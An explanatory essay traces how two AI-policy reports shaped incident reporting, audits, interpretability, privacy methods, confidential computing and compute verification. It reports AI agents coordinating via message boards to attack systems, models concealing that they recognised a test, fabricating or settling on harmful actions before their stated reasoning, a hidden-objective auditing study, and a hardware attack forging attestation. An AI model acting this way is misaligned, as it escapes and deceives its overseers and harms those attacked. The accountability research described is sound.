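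OpenAI voluntarily told the public far more than the four items California requires, but the case also shows the limits of relying on goodwill. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI employees revealed further details at a security conference in August, including that the models had worked together through message boards. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 AI agents had discovered such a board and 700 had joined the attack. But Mission Local notes that the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded.

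Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins within days. This fits the 2020 report's argument that companies risk less by disclosing incidents when others do too, although the two companies may simply have searched their records after hearing OpenAI's news. OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website in May, but that case became public only because Reuters reported it.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the company had once opposed the law. OpenAI's proposal would cover the Hugging Face incident, but it defines a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. A model that escaped and was caught before it approached anyone else's computers might not count,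 even though other developers could learn a lot from it.

The position in Europe is less clear. OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the EU, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the AI Act required it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One likely difficulty is that the act mainly governs models on the European market. OpenAI had already released one of the two models involved, but the rules could be harder to apply to a similar attack by unreleased models alone. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission had since questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

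In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and co-authors urge California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state's first yearly summary is due in 2027 and may contain very little. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. If the summary lists no incidents, readers will not know whether the year was safe, the definition was too narrow or companies failed to report.

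## Evidence from software, chips and computing records

An audit or incident report depends on the quality of the records behind it, as METR's limited view of the Hugging Face incident showed. The other six mechanisms in the 2020 report are technical, and most produce or protect evidence that an auditor, regulator or customer could use.

### Audit trails

An audit trail is a traceable log of the steps in a system's operation, and sometimes of its design and testing. It supports claims about what happened, such as "a doctor reviewed every diagnosis before the patient saw it". Brundage and colleagues cited the aircraft flight recorder as a precedent, which stores several types of data every second so that investigators can reconstruct a crash even if nobody survived.

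Safety engineers also keep documents that connect each safety requirement to the part of the design that should meet it and the test that checked it. If a self-driving car must stop for pedestrians at night, a complete trail would lead from that requirement to the night-time pictures in the training data, then to the tests after dark, and finally to the sensor readings from any accident. IEC 61508, a standard that nuclear power and many other industries use, sets out such links in detail. AI had no equivalent in 2020, although developers could already log code changes, training runs and outputs.

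Accurate records can expose a false account, but only once regulators see them. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to the company Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The Cruise car then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators, although the car had recorded it. California suspended the company's permits, and in 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000.

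A log is weaker evidence if the company can edit it. To make edits detectable, each entry can be given a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing an old entry then changes every later fingerprint. The company could still recompute the whole chain, so somebody outside needs to hold a recent fingerprint for comparison. This method can't detect events that the company never logged.

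The EU's AI Act makes part of this compulsory. Under Article 12 (reproduced in full at artificialintelligenceact.eu), high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice risks and monitor the system in use. The article specifies the minimum contents of the logs only for remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result.

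This duty is one of the postponed high-risk rules and starts on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The amended act, in the version from the Council of the European Union (2026), gives AI in regulated products, such as lifts, until 2 August 2028. A system on the market by then is exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an old hiring program for years without the required logs.

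The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. Brundage and colleagues had recommended in 2020 that standards bodies write requirements for audit trails and publish them free of charge, which such bodies often don't do. The EU's highest court took a step towards free access in 2024, when it ruled that two non-profit groups should have access to European safety standards for toys.

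Even complete logs of a system may miss the cause of a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from the way people and AI work together, so a record of inputs, outputs and errors is not enough. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan and an employee confirms the decision. The log will show that a person reviewed it, but may not show that the review lasted three seconds because the bank expects 500 reviews a day. The bank could record more of the employee's work, but that would mean watching its staff more closely.

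### Interpretability

A log can record what a model did without showing why. Interpretability researchers try to explain how and why a model produces its answers. Their work could support claims such as "this model does not use race to decide who gets a loan", which are hard to establish from outputs alone.

Brundage and colleagues wrote that a good explanation must be useful to the person receiving it and *faithful*, meaning that it accurately describes what the model does. A regulator may want to know how a credit model treats all applicants, while a rejected applicant wants to know what to change. An explanation can be clear without being faithful. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that their income was too low when the model had relied mostly on their postcode.

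Faithfulness is hard to test because there is usually no correct answer to compare the explanation with, but researchers can still catch some bad methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a model. When they replaced the model's parameters with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned, some methods still produced nearly the same highlights. Those highlights depended mostly on the picture's outlines, so they could not have explained the model's reasoning. Brundage and colleagues warned that misleading explanations could create "unjustified trust".

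Another approach is to give a model a known flaw and test whether people can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. The successful teams used interpretability tools but also searched the training data, so the exercise is better evidence for the value of access to weights and training data than for interpretability alone.

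By 2026, Anthropic was using interpretability in its own checks before releasing a model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, describes a tool called a *natural language autoencoder*. The tool turns the numbers inside the model at one point in a text into a description in ordinary words. An AI investigator read conversations alongside these descriptions and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written. Claude then sorted the findings into groups, and people reviewed the groups.

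In a long simulated conversation about emotional support, the descriptions referred to the exchange as a test with a grader, although neither the prompts nor the model's replies had mentioned one. In other cases, the descriptions indicated that the model had made something up and internally represented it as made up. Sometimes the model seemed to have decided on a harmful action before it wrote out its reasoning about whether to take it. Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, had similarly found signs that the model represented some reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out.

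A reviewer who read only the model's written reasoning would probably have missed these cases. Mythos 5.1 was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appeared in that reasoning, so evidence from other sources is more valuable. But the investigation concentrated on conversations that monitoring had flagged, mostly with an early version of the model, so it can't show how often the released model behaves this way. The descriptions of the model's internal state might also be fluent but wrong. A good test would be to alter that state and see whether the behaviour changed as expected from the description.

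Anthropic did not consider any of the patterns a sign of significant misalignment. An outside auditor would need access to the model's internals to challenge that judgement.

### Private computation

Hospitals could often train a better diagnostic model together than separately, but patients may not want their records to leave the hospital. The Verifiable Claims Report described several methods developers could use to support a claim that they can learn from data without exposing the people in it.

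| Method | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Each phone or hospital trains on its own data and sends back only changes to the model | The model may memorise personal data, which someone could extract |
| Encrypted computation | Computers calculate with data they cannot read | The calculation is slow, and the result itself may reveal something |
| Differential privacy | Random noise hides each person's contribution | The noise reduces accuracy |

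Federated learning, differential privacy and encryption work best together. Federated learning leaves the raw data where it is, and differential privacy makes that data harder to recover from the finished model. Neither stops someone from stealing the model, but encryption can help prevent that.

A simple form of encrypted computation needs only addition. Suppose three hospitals want to know their total number of cases of a rare disease without revealing their own figures. One has 120 cases. It splits this into three numbers that add up to 120, such as 5,000, −7,000 and 2,120, choosing the first two at random. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the other hospitals, which can't work out the 120 from a single number. The other hospitals do the same with their own figures. Each hospital then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum, and the three sums add up to the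 total number of cases.

Training a large model also takes a huge number of multiplications, which take much more computing power when the data is encrypted. Companies have therefore mostly used encrypted computation for smaller jobs. Apple's phones, for example, can use it to look up a landmark in a photograph without revealing the photograph to Apple.

Brundage and colleagues explained differential privacy with a survey in which people flip a coin before answering. Suppose the question is whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Nobody can be sure that a person who said "yes" cheated, because the answer may have come from the coin.

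The survey still shows the overall rate. If the true share of cheats is *t*, the half of people who answer truthfully contribute *t*/2 in "yes" answers, and the second coin adds another quarter, so the expected share of "yes" answers is *t*/2 + 0.25. If 40% say yes, *t* is 2 × (0.40 − 0.25), or 30%.

A number usually written as ε (epsilon) measures the strength of the protection. Changing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>. In this survey, a cheat says "yes" 75% of the time and an honest taxpayer says it 25% of the time, so the factor is 3 and ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A "yes" raises the estimated probability that the person cheated from 30% to about 56%, which is far from proof.

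This privacy makes the result less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about six percentage points, compared with three if everyone told the truth. The protection also weakens if the same people answer repeatedly. After five answers with new coin flips, the factor grows from 3 to 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, and anyone who says "yes" all five times has almost certainly cheated.

A company can therefore advertise differential privacy and provide very little of it. If ε is 10, the factor is about 22,000. To make the claim verifiable, the company has to publish ε and say whether the guarantee covers everything about a person or only one record. Experts also need to check the code, since a small programming error can remove the protection.

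The 2020 Verifiable Claims Report recommended that developers share tools for private computation and measure them against common standards. This has gone fairly well for differential privacy. Google and Meta publish free software for it, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology finished guidelines for evaluating claims of differential privacy in March 2025.

But differential privacy still lowers the quality of language models. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from the beginning with differential privacy, with ε no higher than 2. In Google's comparison, it performed about as well as ordinary models of a similar size from roughly five years earlier. A company competing to have the best chatbot would find such a loss of quality hard to accept. VaultGemma's guarantee also covers only single passages of 1,024 tokens (words or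 parts of words), so a person whose details appear in many passages gets weaker protection.

### Secure hardware

The 2018 Malicious Use Report discussed whether chip makers could build features into AI hardware to prevent copying, restrict access and make activity easier to audit. By 2020, ordinary processors often had secure enclaves, such as the one that stores face recognition data on an iPhone, but specialised AI chips mostly lacked them. Brundage and colleagues noted that a maker would have to pay for the security work again with each new design, a heavy cost for a small company that sells few chips.

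An enclave can support a company's claim that nobody but the customer, including the company's own engineers, can read the customer's data. The customer can check this through remote attestation, which uses reports signed by the chip.

Brundage and colleagues cited a test of Myelin, a system that trained a small image-recognition model inside an enclave on an ordinary processor. Each pass through the training data took 12.9 minutes instead of 12.3, about 5% longer. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%, so the model got about a fifth more pictures wrong. The loss probably came from differential privacy, which Myelin also used, because an enclave should not change the result of a calculation. The slowdown was modest, but the model had fewer than half a million parameters, and leading language models were already thousands of times larger.

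AI chips have since gained similar protection, which the industry calls *confidential computing*. NVIDIA introduced it with the H100 chip, announced in 2022. The H100 and a protected area on an ordinary processor encrypt the data that passes between them. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found that the protection slowed language models by less than 7% for most typical requests, and hardly at all for the largest models and longest texts.

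Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, is a public service built on the same principle, using Apple's own chips. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the software that its servers run, and a phone will send data only to a server that can prove it is running a published version. This is close to what the translation company in the earlier example would need.

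Enclaves could also help with audits. A developer may fear leaking its model's weights, and an evaluator may fear revealing its test questions. If both put their material into an enclave that releases only the score, neither has to trust the other with it. OpenMined, an open-source group led by 2020 report co-author Andrew Trask, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using an old public model in place of a valuable one.

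The main weakness is physical access. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors. With these keys, they could forge attestation reports that made an unprotected machine look protected. They also showed how to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing, which relies on those processors.

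Intel and AMD do not promise to stop physical attacks of this kind. That may be acceptable to a customer who trusts a data centre's guards and worries only about hackers, but it is a serious problem for anyone checking the company that owns the data centre, because that company can open the machines whenever it likes. An auditor would also need safeguards such as seals on the equipment, cameras or unannounced visits.

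Brundage and colleagues thought one of the most promising guarantees was that a model would never leave a particular chip. That would be harder to arrange now because the largest models run on many chips at once, so the guarantee would have to cover all of those chips and the connections between them.

### Checks by and on cloud providers

According to the 2020 report, customers need ways to check the cloud providers they rent computers from, and those providers can also check their customers.

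A customer who pays for a large model might receive answers from a smaller, cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, describes a way to detect this without special hardware. Because a model's answers to the same question vary, the test collects several answers to each question and compares their overall distribution with that of the original model. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 failed. Some providers may have compressed the model to save money, which does not necessarily make it much worse. The test requires a trusted copy of the original model, but nobody outside the company has one for a closed model.

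Brundage and colleagues suggested that cloud providers could extend their existing identity checks and acceptable-use rules to cover misuse of AI. They also proposed a forum where providers could compare ways of detecting such misuse. Since even large AI developers rented much of their computing power, a few providers could affect a large part of the industry.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could be used maliciously. The department had not finalized the rule when President Biden left office a year later.

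Such checks conflict with confidential computing, which prevents a provider from reading what its customers are doing. This protects customers from spying, but it also means the provider cannot tell whether they are designing a vaccine or writing malicious software. The provider can still count how many chips a customer rents and for how long.

### Measuring compute

In 2020 developers had no standard way to report how much compute they used. They might mix different types of chips or start from a model that someone else had trained, and each developer could decide what to include. Brundage and colleagues recommended that at least one laboratory account for the compute used in a single project in great detail, to see whether others could do the same. They thought such records could help auditors notice undeclared work and help employees find out what their own company was doing. They did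 not want to require this much detail from everyone because of the cost.

A simplified example shows how the auditor's check could work. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, two to make the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a company says it trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the training should have taken about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

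Suppose the company also had 10,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. Together they could have done about 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which leaves 4.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> unaccounted for. That would be enough to train a second model with about 45 billion parameters on the same amount of text.

The company could have used the unexplained computation innocently, to run small experiments, serve customers or restart after breakdowns. Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model. The estimate also depends heavily on the speed of the chips. If each performed only 2.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, the total would be about 6.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, leaving almost nothing unexplained. The auditor therefore needs detailed usage records as well as a count of the chips.

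The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model in December 2024 for outsiders to try a similar check. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the smaller number belongs in the formula. Using the larger one would make the result 18 times too high. The main training stage used 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives a total of about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours for this stage, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for each chip. That is roughly a third of the chip's maximum speed for 16-bit numbers, so the reported chip-hours are plausible.

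But DeepSeek did much of the computation with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process about twice as fast. The amount of work in an operation can therefore vary, as Brundage and colleagues had pointed out. DeepSeek also stated that its well-known cost figure of $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments, though many readers took it as the cost of developing the whole model.

### Compute thresholds

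Governments have based legal rules on these calculations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. California's threshold is ten times higher, as was the one in President Biden's revoked executive order on AI. California also counts later training that adapts the model.

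The example above shows why an auditor might care about missing compute. A model trained with 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations falls below the European threshold. If the company had secretly used the other 4.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> to train the same model further, the total would be just above the threshold, and the company would have extra legal duties.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that describe two ways to estimate training compute. A developer can estimate it from the model's design, as in the formula, or from the number of chips and how heavily it used them. An auditor can learn more by comparing the two estimates than from either alone. The guidelines are the closest thing so far to the common method that Brundage and colleagues wanted, though they cover only what the law requires.

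A training-compute threshold is easy to apply before anyone has tested a model, but compute is a poor measure of danger. Better training methods produce the same ability with less compute, so more capable models gradually fall below a fixed threshold. A small company can also train a model on a much larger model's answers. And a model may perform much better if it uses more compute on each answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. Thresholds are more defensible for deciding which models to examine closely than for deciding which ones are dangerous.

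### Verifying international agreements

A treaty limiting AI training would need a stronger version of the same check, because a government might falsify its records. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, proposed that AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. A developer would keep a record of each large training run. Inspectors could then check that the fingerprints on some of the chips matched a declared run, partly by repeating short stretches of the training.

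Inspectors could check a random sample of chips. If a country used 1,000 of its 10,000 chips for a forbidden project, a random sample of 29 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that took part. But this works only if inspectors know about all the chips, so Shavit also proposed tracking chips from the factory. A secret data centre would defeat the scheme. False fingerprints might defeat it too, and TEE.fail suggests that a determined government could find a way to make chips save them.

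*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, including Miles Brundage, combines six approaches that could fail independently. One relies on security features in the chips. Two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, which the rival state could help to design. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If the approaches were independent and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that all six would miss it would be under 2%. They may not be independent in practice, because a state that can silence its engineers may also be able to interfere with the devices.

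Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI this way, but that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them. They also warned that the same tools could help governments abuse or concentrate power.

### Computing power for academics

The last of the ten mechanisms is public funding of compute for academics, who have less at stake in a company's claims than its own staff. Brundage and colleagues gave several uses for it, including building open alternatives to commercial models, repeating a company's training to check how much compute it took, and automated stress testing, in which one AI system searches for the situations most likely to make another fail. Engineers were already using this method on software that prevents aircraft collisions.

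In January 2023 an American government task force proposed a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation started a smaller pilot a year later with other agencies and companies. NVIDIA offered $30 million in technology and Microsoft $20 million in computing credits. The pilot has helped several hundred research teams, but it relies partly on donations from the industry that academics are supposed to scrutinise. Brundage and colleagues had warned that corporate support was not a reliable long-term solution, because it depends on a company's fortunes.

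Even the full proposal, at about $430 million a year, would be small compared with industry spending. Meta alone spent about $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres and servers.

Other governments have built public machines. Isambard-AI, which opened fully at the University of Bristol in July 2025, cost £225 million and has 5,448 NVIDIA chips. By then the AI company xAI had about 200,000 at one site in Memphis. If each of Isambard's chips performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second and nobody else used the machine, it could repeat the training of the 70-billion-parameter model in about 34 days. Training a model at California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about a year and a half. Academics can therefore check some claims about training directly, but not claims about the largest models.

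Most checks don't require training a model from scratch. An academic who wants to study an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes of memory to hold it at 16-bit precision, which two high-end AI chips can provide. Open-weight models have probably helped academic scrutiny more than public computing programmes have, despite security worries about them. With closed models, a university with thousands of chips would still need the company's permission to examine the internals, so a shortage of compute is often not the main obstacle.

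## How the reports reached laboratories and governments

Many of the practices in the two reports have spread, but the reports may not be the reason. Red teaming, audits and bounties were already established in other fields, and other people had suggested them for AI. In April 2019, the month of the San Francisco workshop, an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines that recommended red teams and bug bounties for AI systems. A month later, the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles that included keeping traceable records of data and decisions. Charlotte Stix, who co-wrote the 2020 report, also coordinated the Commission's expert group, so some of the report's ideas may have come from the guidelines.

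Three kinds of evidence are better signs of a report's influence than a resemblance between its proposals and later policies: a later document cites the report, someone involved in a decision says the report mattered, or a distinctive proposal reappears in the work of a person who helped write it. None of these is conclusive, since people cite things they have barely read and authors tend to remember their own work as important.

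OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 quotes the 2020 report's definition of red teaming, and Brundage worked at the company at the time. The quotation shows that the wording came from the report, but OpenAI might well have hired outside testers without it.

### The House of Lords and other official readers

Belfield, who co-wrote the 2018 Malicious Use Report, wrote in *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* that the report "was featured" in *AI in the UK*, the report of a House of Lords committee on AI. The Lords published *AI in the UK* in April 2018, two months after the Malicious Use Report came out.

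The Lords committee's section on criminal misuse covers much of the same ground as the Malicious Use Report, but its footnotes cite other sources. On spear phishing, it cites written evidence from the Future of Humanity Institute. It also cites the Black Hat survey, which the committee had looked up on Cylance's website in January 2018, before the Malicious Use Report came out. The Lords wrote that 62% of those surveyed believed hackers were already using machine learning, whereas Brundage and colleagues reported that 62% expected it within 12 months.

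Committee members also visited Cambridge, where researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence told them that AI researchers were often naive about how others might apply their work. The Cambridge researchers suggested that about 1% of AI research on applications with a high risk of misuse should stay unpublished. Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute agreed that researchers had a duty to avoid obvious misuse but preferred guidelines to fixed rules. He cited 3D printing, which can produce both illegal guns and major medical advances.

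The committee then recommended that universities and research councils fund AI researchers only after they had explained how others might misuse their work and what they would do to prevent it. This is tougher than the 2018 report, which asked researchers to take misuse seriously but did not make funding depend on it. The institutes behind the Malicious Use Report therefore had some influence on the Lords, but probably more through evidence and meetings than through the report.

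*AI in the UK* also contains ideas that readers could easily credit to the 2020 report. NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, proposed that the government consider compulsory third-party checks of AI systems. Chris Hankin of Imperial College London described bug bounties as a useful precedent. Both gave evidence about two years before the Verifiable Claims Report appeared.

In the United States, Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2018 report, testified about AI policy to a House subcommittee in April 2018. In September, the subcommittee's leaders published a paper that treated malicious use as one of four main challenges, along with jobs, privacy and bias. The report's ideas could plausibly have reached Congress through Clark. However, Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity scholar who did not co-write the report, testified at the same hearing, and Congress had discussed the misuse of AI before 2018.

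*Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* resembles the 2018 report most closely. UNICRI (2020), the UN crime institute, worked on it with Europol and Trend Micro and announced it on 19 November 2020. Its title is nearly the same, and it warns of "digital, physical, and political threats", the same three domains as the 2018 report. It distinguishes "uses", in which criminals use AI as a tool, from "abuses", in which they attack someone else's AI system, both of which the 2018 report covers.

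Trend Micro and its partners attribute their findings to their own contributions and a March 2020 workshop that included cybercrime investigators and members of the International Criminal Court. Their introduction does not mention the 2018 report. They cite a 2017 conference talk about fooling malware detectors by Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote the 2018 report, but the talk came before that report, so the citation shows only that both groups drew on the same research. Given the title of Trend Micro and its partners' report, somebody involved had probably read the Malicious Use Report, but it is hard to say what they took from it.

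The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, recommends that independent assessors, or at least staff who did not build a system, help to evaluate it. This fits the 2020 report, but it is also ordinary advice in risk management, so it may not reflect the report's influence.

### Press and expert reactions

Much of the alarm in the 2018 press coverage came from the authors' own institutions. The University of Cambridge announced "a clarion call" about a "clear and present danger" and forecast rapid growth in cybercrime over the next decade. The report's claims about anything beyond five years were more cautious.

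Gizmodo repeated the alarm, but wrote that the report covered "the next five to ten years" and listed five main recommendations instead of four. It doubted the remedies, calling a "culture of responsibility" among developers implausible and adding "good luck with that". It predicted that the warnings would be ignored until people felt the harm themselves, and said politicians were not ready for something so futuristic. The Lords published their section on misuse two months later, so at least some politicians were already interested.

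Cambridge announced the 2020 report in much the same language, and such announcements are poor evidence of how important a report is. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk called it another "clarion call" and another "ground-breaking report", and said nobody had analysed its subject comprehensively "until now". It also counted 58 experts, one fewer than the title page lists.

Ilia Kolochenko, the security executive who doubted the 2018 forecasts, accepted that criminals already used simple machine learning. But he thought their attacks succeeded because organisations neglected basic security, and that AI was only an "auxiliary accelerator". In 2026 Google found that attackers still relied on stolen passwords and outdated software, which partly supports his view, although acceleration has mattered more than he expected.

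The Electronic Frontier Foundation took part in the 2018 report through Peter Eckersley, its chief computer scientist. EFF also made its own submission to the House of Lords committee, which listed it among witnesses who thought existing law was adequate and among those worried about premature regulation. EFF's position is compatible with the 2018 report's warning about clumsy rules, but it shows that an institution could contribute to a report about grave dangers without wanting new AI laws.

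Academic citation counts are a poor measure of either report's effect on policy. They include papers that mention the 2018 report once, as a general reference for the dangers of AI, and leave out officials who read it carefully but did not cite it. Counts also vary by database, and Google Scholar's are usually higher than those from databases that cover mainly journals because it includes many preprints and policy papers.

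### The 2021 article in *Science*

The most deliberate attempt to bring the 2020 report to a wider audience was *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, which *Science* published on 10 December 2021. Avin and colleagues reduced the report to a few pages. The original had sorted its mechanisms into institutions, software and hardware, but the article divided seven mechanisms into two groups according to who would carry them out.

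| Purpose | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Help developers improve their own practice | Red teaming, audit trails, interpretability, privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Give outsiders a reason to evaluate developers | Third-party audits, bias and safety bounties, incident sharing |

This arrangement is more useful to readers deciding whom to believe, because it puts red teaming among the things a company does for itself, whereas the 2020 report grouped it with audits. Avin and colleagues suggested, though, that an independent body could run the exercises, partly to avoid antitrust problems between competitors.

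The article also distinguishes trust in a technology from trust in the people behind it. The first depends mostly on whether the technology works reliably, while the second also depends on people's motives and integrity. Most of the seven mechanisms provide little evidence about motives. For example, an auditor might confirm that a company had run every test it promised without learning whether the company would keep running them once they became expensive.

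Avin and colleagues emphasized consequences more than the 2020 report did. They wrote that audits could build trust only if failing one had meaningful consequences, and that auditors needed protection when they raised concerns. They thought incident sharing might become a legal requirement. They also stressed that developers who offered bounties still had a duty to find faults before release.

By then the European Commission had proposed its AI Act. Avin and colleagues noted in the article that the proposal included incident sharing, audit trails and third-party auditors, and used it as an example of regulation that such mechanisms make possible. They did not claim that the Commission had taken these ideas from them, and the earlier EU guidelines are a more obvious source for some of the ideas.

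### Where the authors went

Many contributors to the reports later gained influence over AI companies or public policy.

| Person | Part in the reports | Later positions |
|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | Lead author of both | OpenAI, 2018 to 2024; then co-founder of AVERI |
| Shahar Avin | Lead author of both | Continued research and policy advice from Cambridge |
| Jack Clark | Co-author of both | Co-founder of Anthropic; US National AI Advisory Committee from 2022 |
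| Dario Amodei | Co-author in 2018 | Co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic |
| Helen Toner | Co-author of both | Center for Security and Emerging Technology from 2019; OpenAI's board, 2021 to 2023 |
| Amanda Askell | At both workshops; co-author in 2020 | Anthropic, working on the character of its Claude models |
| Peter Eckersley | Co-author of both | Partnership on AI; died in 2022 |
| Jade Leung | Co-author in 2020 | Technical head of the UK AI Security Institute; adviser to the prime minister |

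These careers show that people who had thought about misuse and verification were later in a position to act on their ideas, but the reports may not have put them there. The organisers invited many of them because they were already promising or well connected, and some would probably have risen as far without either report. Their employers also had many other reasons for what they did.

A co-author's later career is better evidence of a report's influence when that person went on to work on one of its specific proposals. Brundage is the clearest example, since the 2020 report recommended a task force on third-party auditing and he later founded an institute to work on such auditing. The link to Amodei's 2026 plan to put outside evaluators inside AI companies is weaker because he did not co-write the 2020 report, although his colleagues Clark and Askell did.

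The 2020 report may also have influenced European policy through Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who both co-wrote it. Anderljung had also co-written the *Science* article. In 2024 the European Commission chose independent experts to lead the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Bengio chaired one of the four working groups, and Anderljung was a vice-chair of another. The finished code includes outside evaluation and incident reporting. The two men may have strengthened these parts, but they may not have been their source, because the AI Act already required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and many companies and campaigners commented on the drafts.

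The 2020 report's influence on Toner's time on OpenAI's board is harder to judge. In October 2023, Toner and two colleagues published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about "costly signals", actions that make a promise believable because someone who did not mean to keep it would lose by taking them. The 2020 report's main problem was similar. One passage in the paper compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected. In November the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, but he returned within days and Toner left. The paper shows that Toner was still interested in credible promises after the 2020 report, but the dismissal is not evidence of the report's influence, because any director would want honest information from a chief executive.

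Avin stayed closer to government than to industry. He co-wrote a briefing paper with Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) that offered the UK government a framework for its approach to AI risk. Jess Whittlestone, who had earlier criticised the division between near-term and long-term AI research, was also a co-author.

Eight years after his committee's report, Clement-Jones (2026) cited the espionage campaign that Anthropic had detected in September 2025. He was speaking in *AI Systems*, a House of Lords debate on the risks of AI. Two co-authors of the Malicious Use report had helped to found Anthropic, and by then they could probably affect a debate about misuse more through what the company disclosed than through anything they had written in 2018.

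### How the authors have looked back

In an early account of what followed the 2018 report, Belfield said that the authors had advised several governments, companies and civil society groups on its recommendations. They had also run workshops with the Alan Turing Institute on "epistemic security", which means protecting a society's ability to find and share reliable information. Avin then co-wrote a 2020 report on the subject with Briers, who had preferred guidelines to rules in his evidence to the Lords. Belfield's account is good evidence that the Malicious Use Report led to further work, because he was describing activities that he and his colleagues had organised.

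Belfield also listed other "promising developments", such as OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 and a call from within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, for peer reviewers to consider a paper's social impact. These are weaker evidence of the 2018 report's influence, and Belfield did not claim that the report had caused them. He attributed some of the public interest in the subject to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The scandal broke a month after the report came out, so their effects are difficult to separate.

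When Brundage left OpenAI, he explained in an October 2024 essay that he wanted to be more independent and that it had become hard to publish on everything he thought important while working there. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AI that could match people at most work. The essay supports one of the 2020 report's assumptions, that outsiders can check some things better than a company's own staff, although it was not a review of the report.

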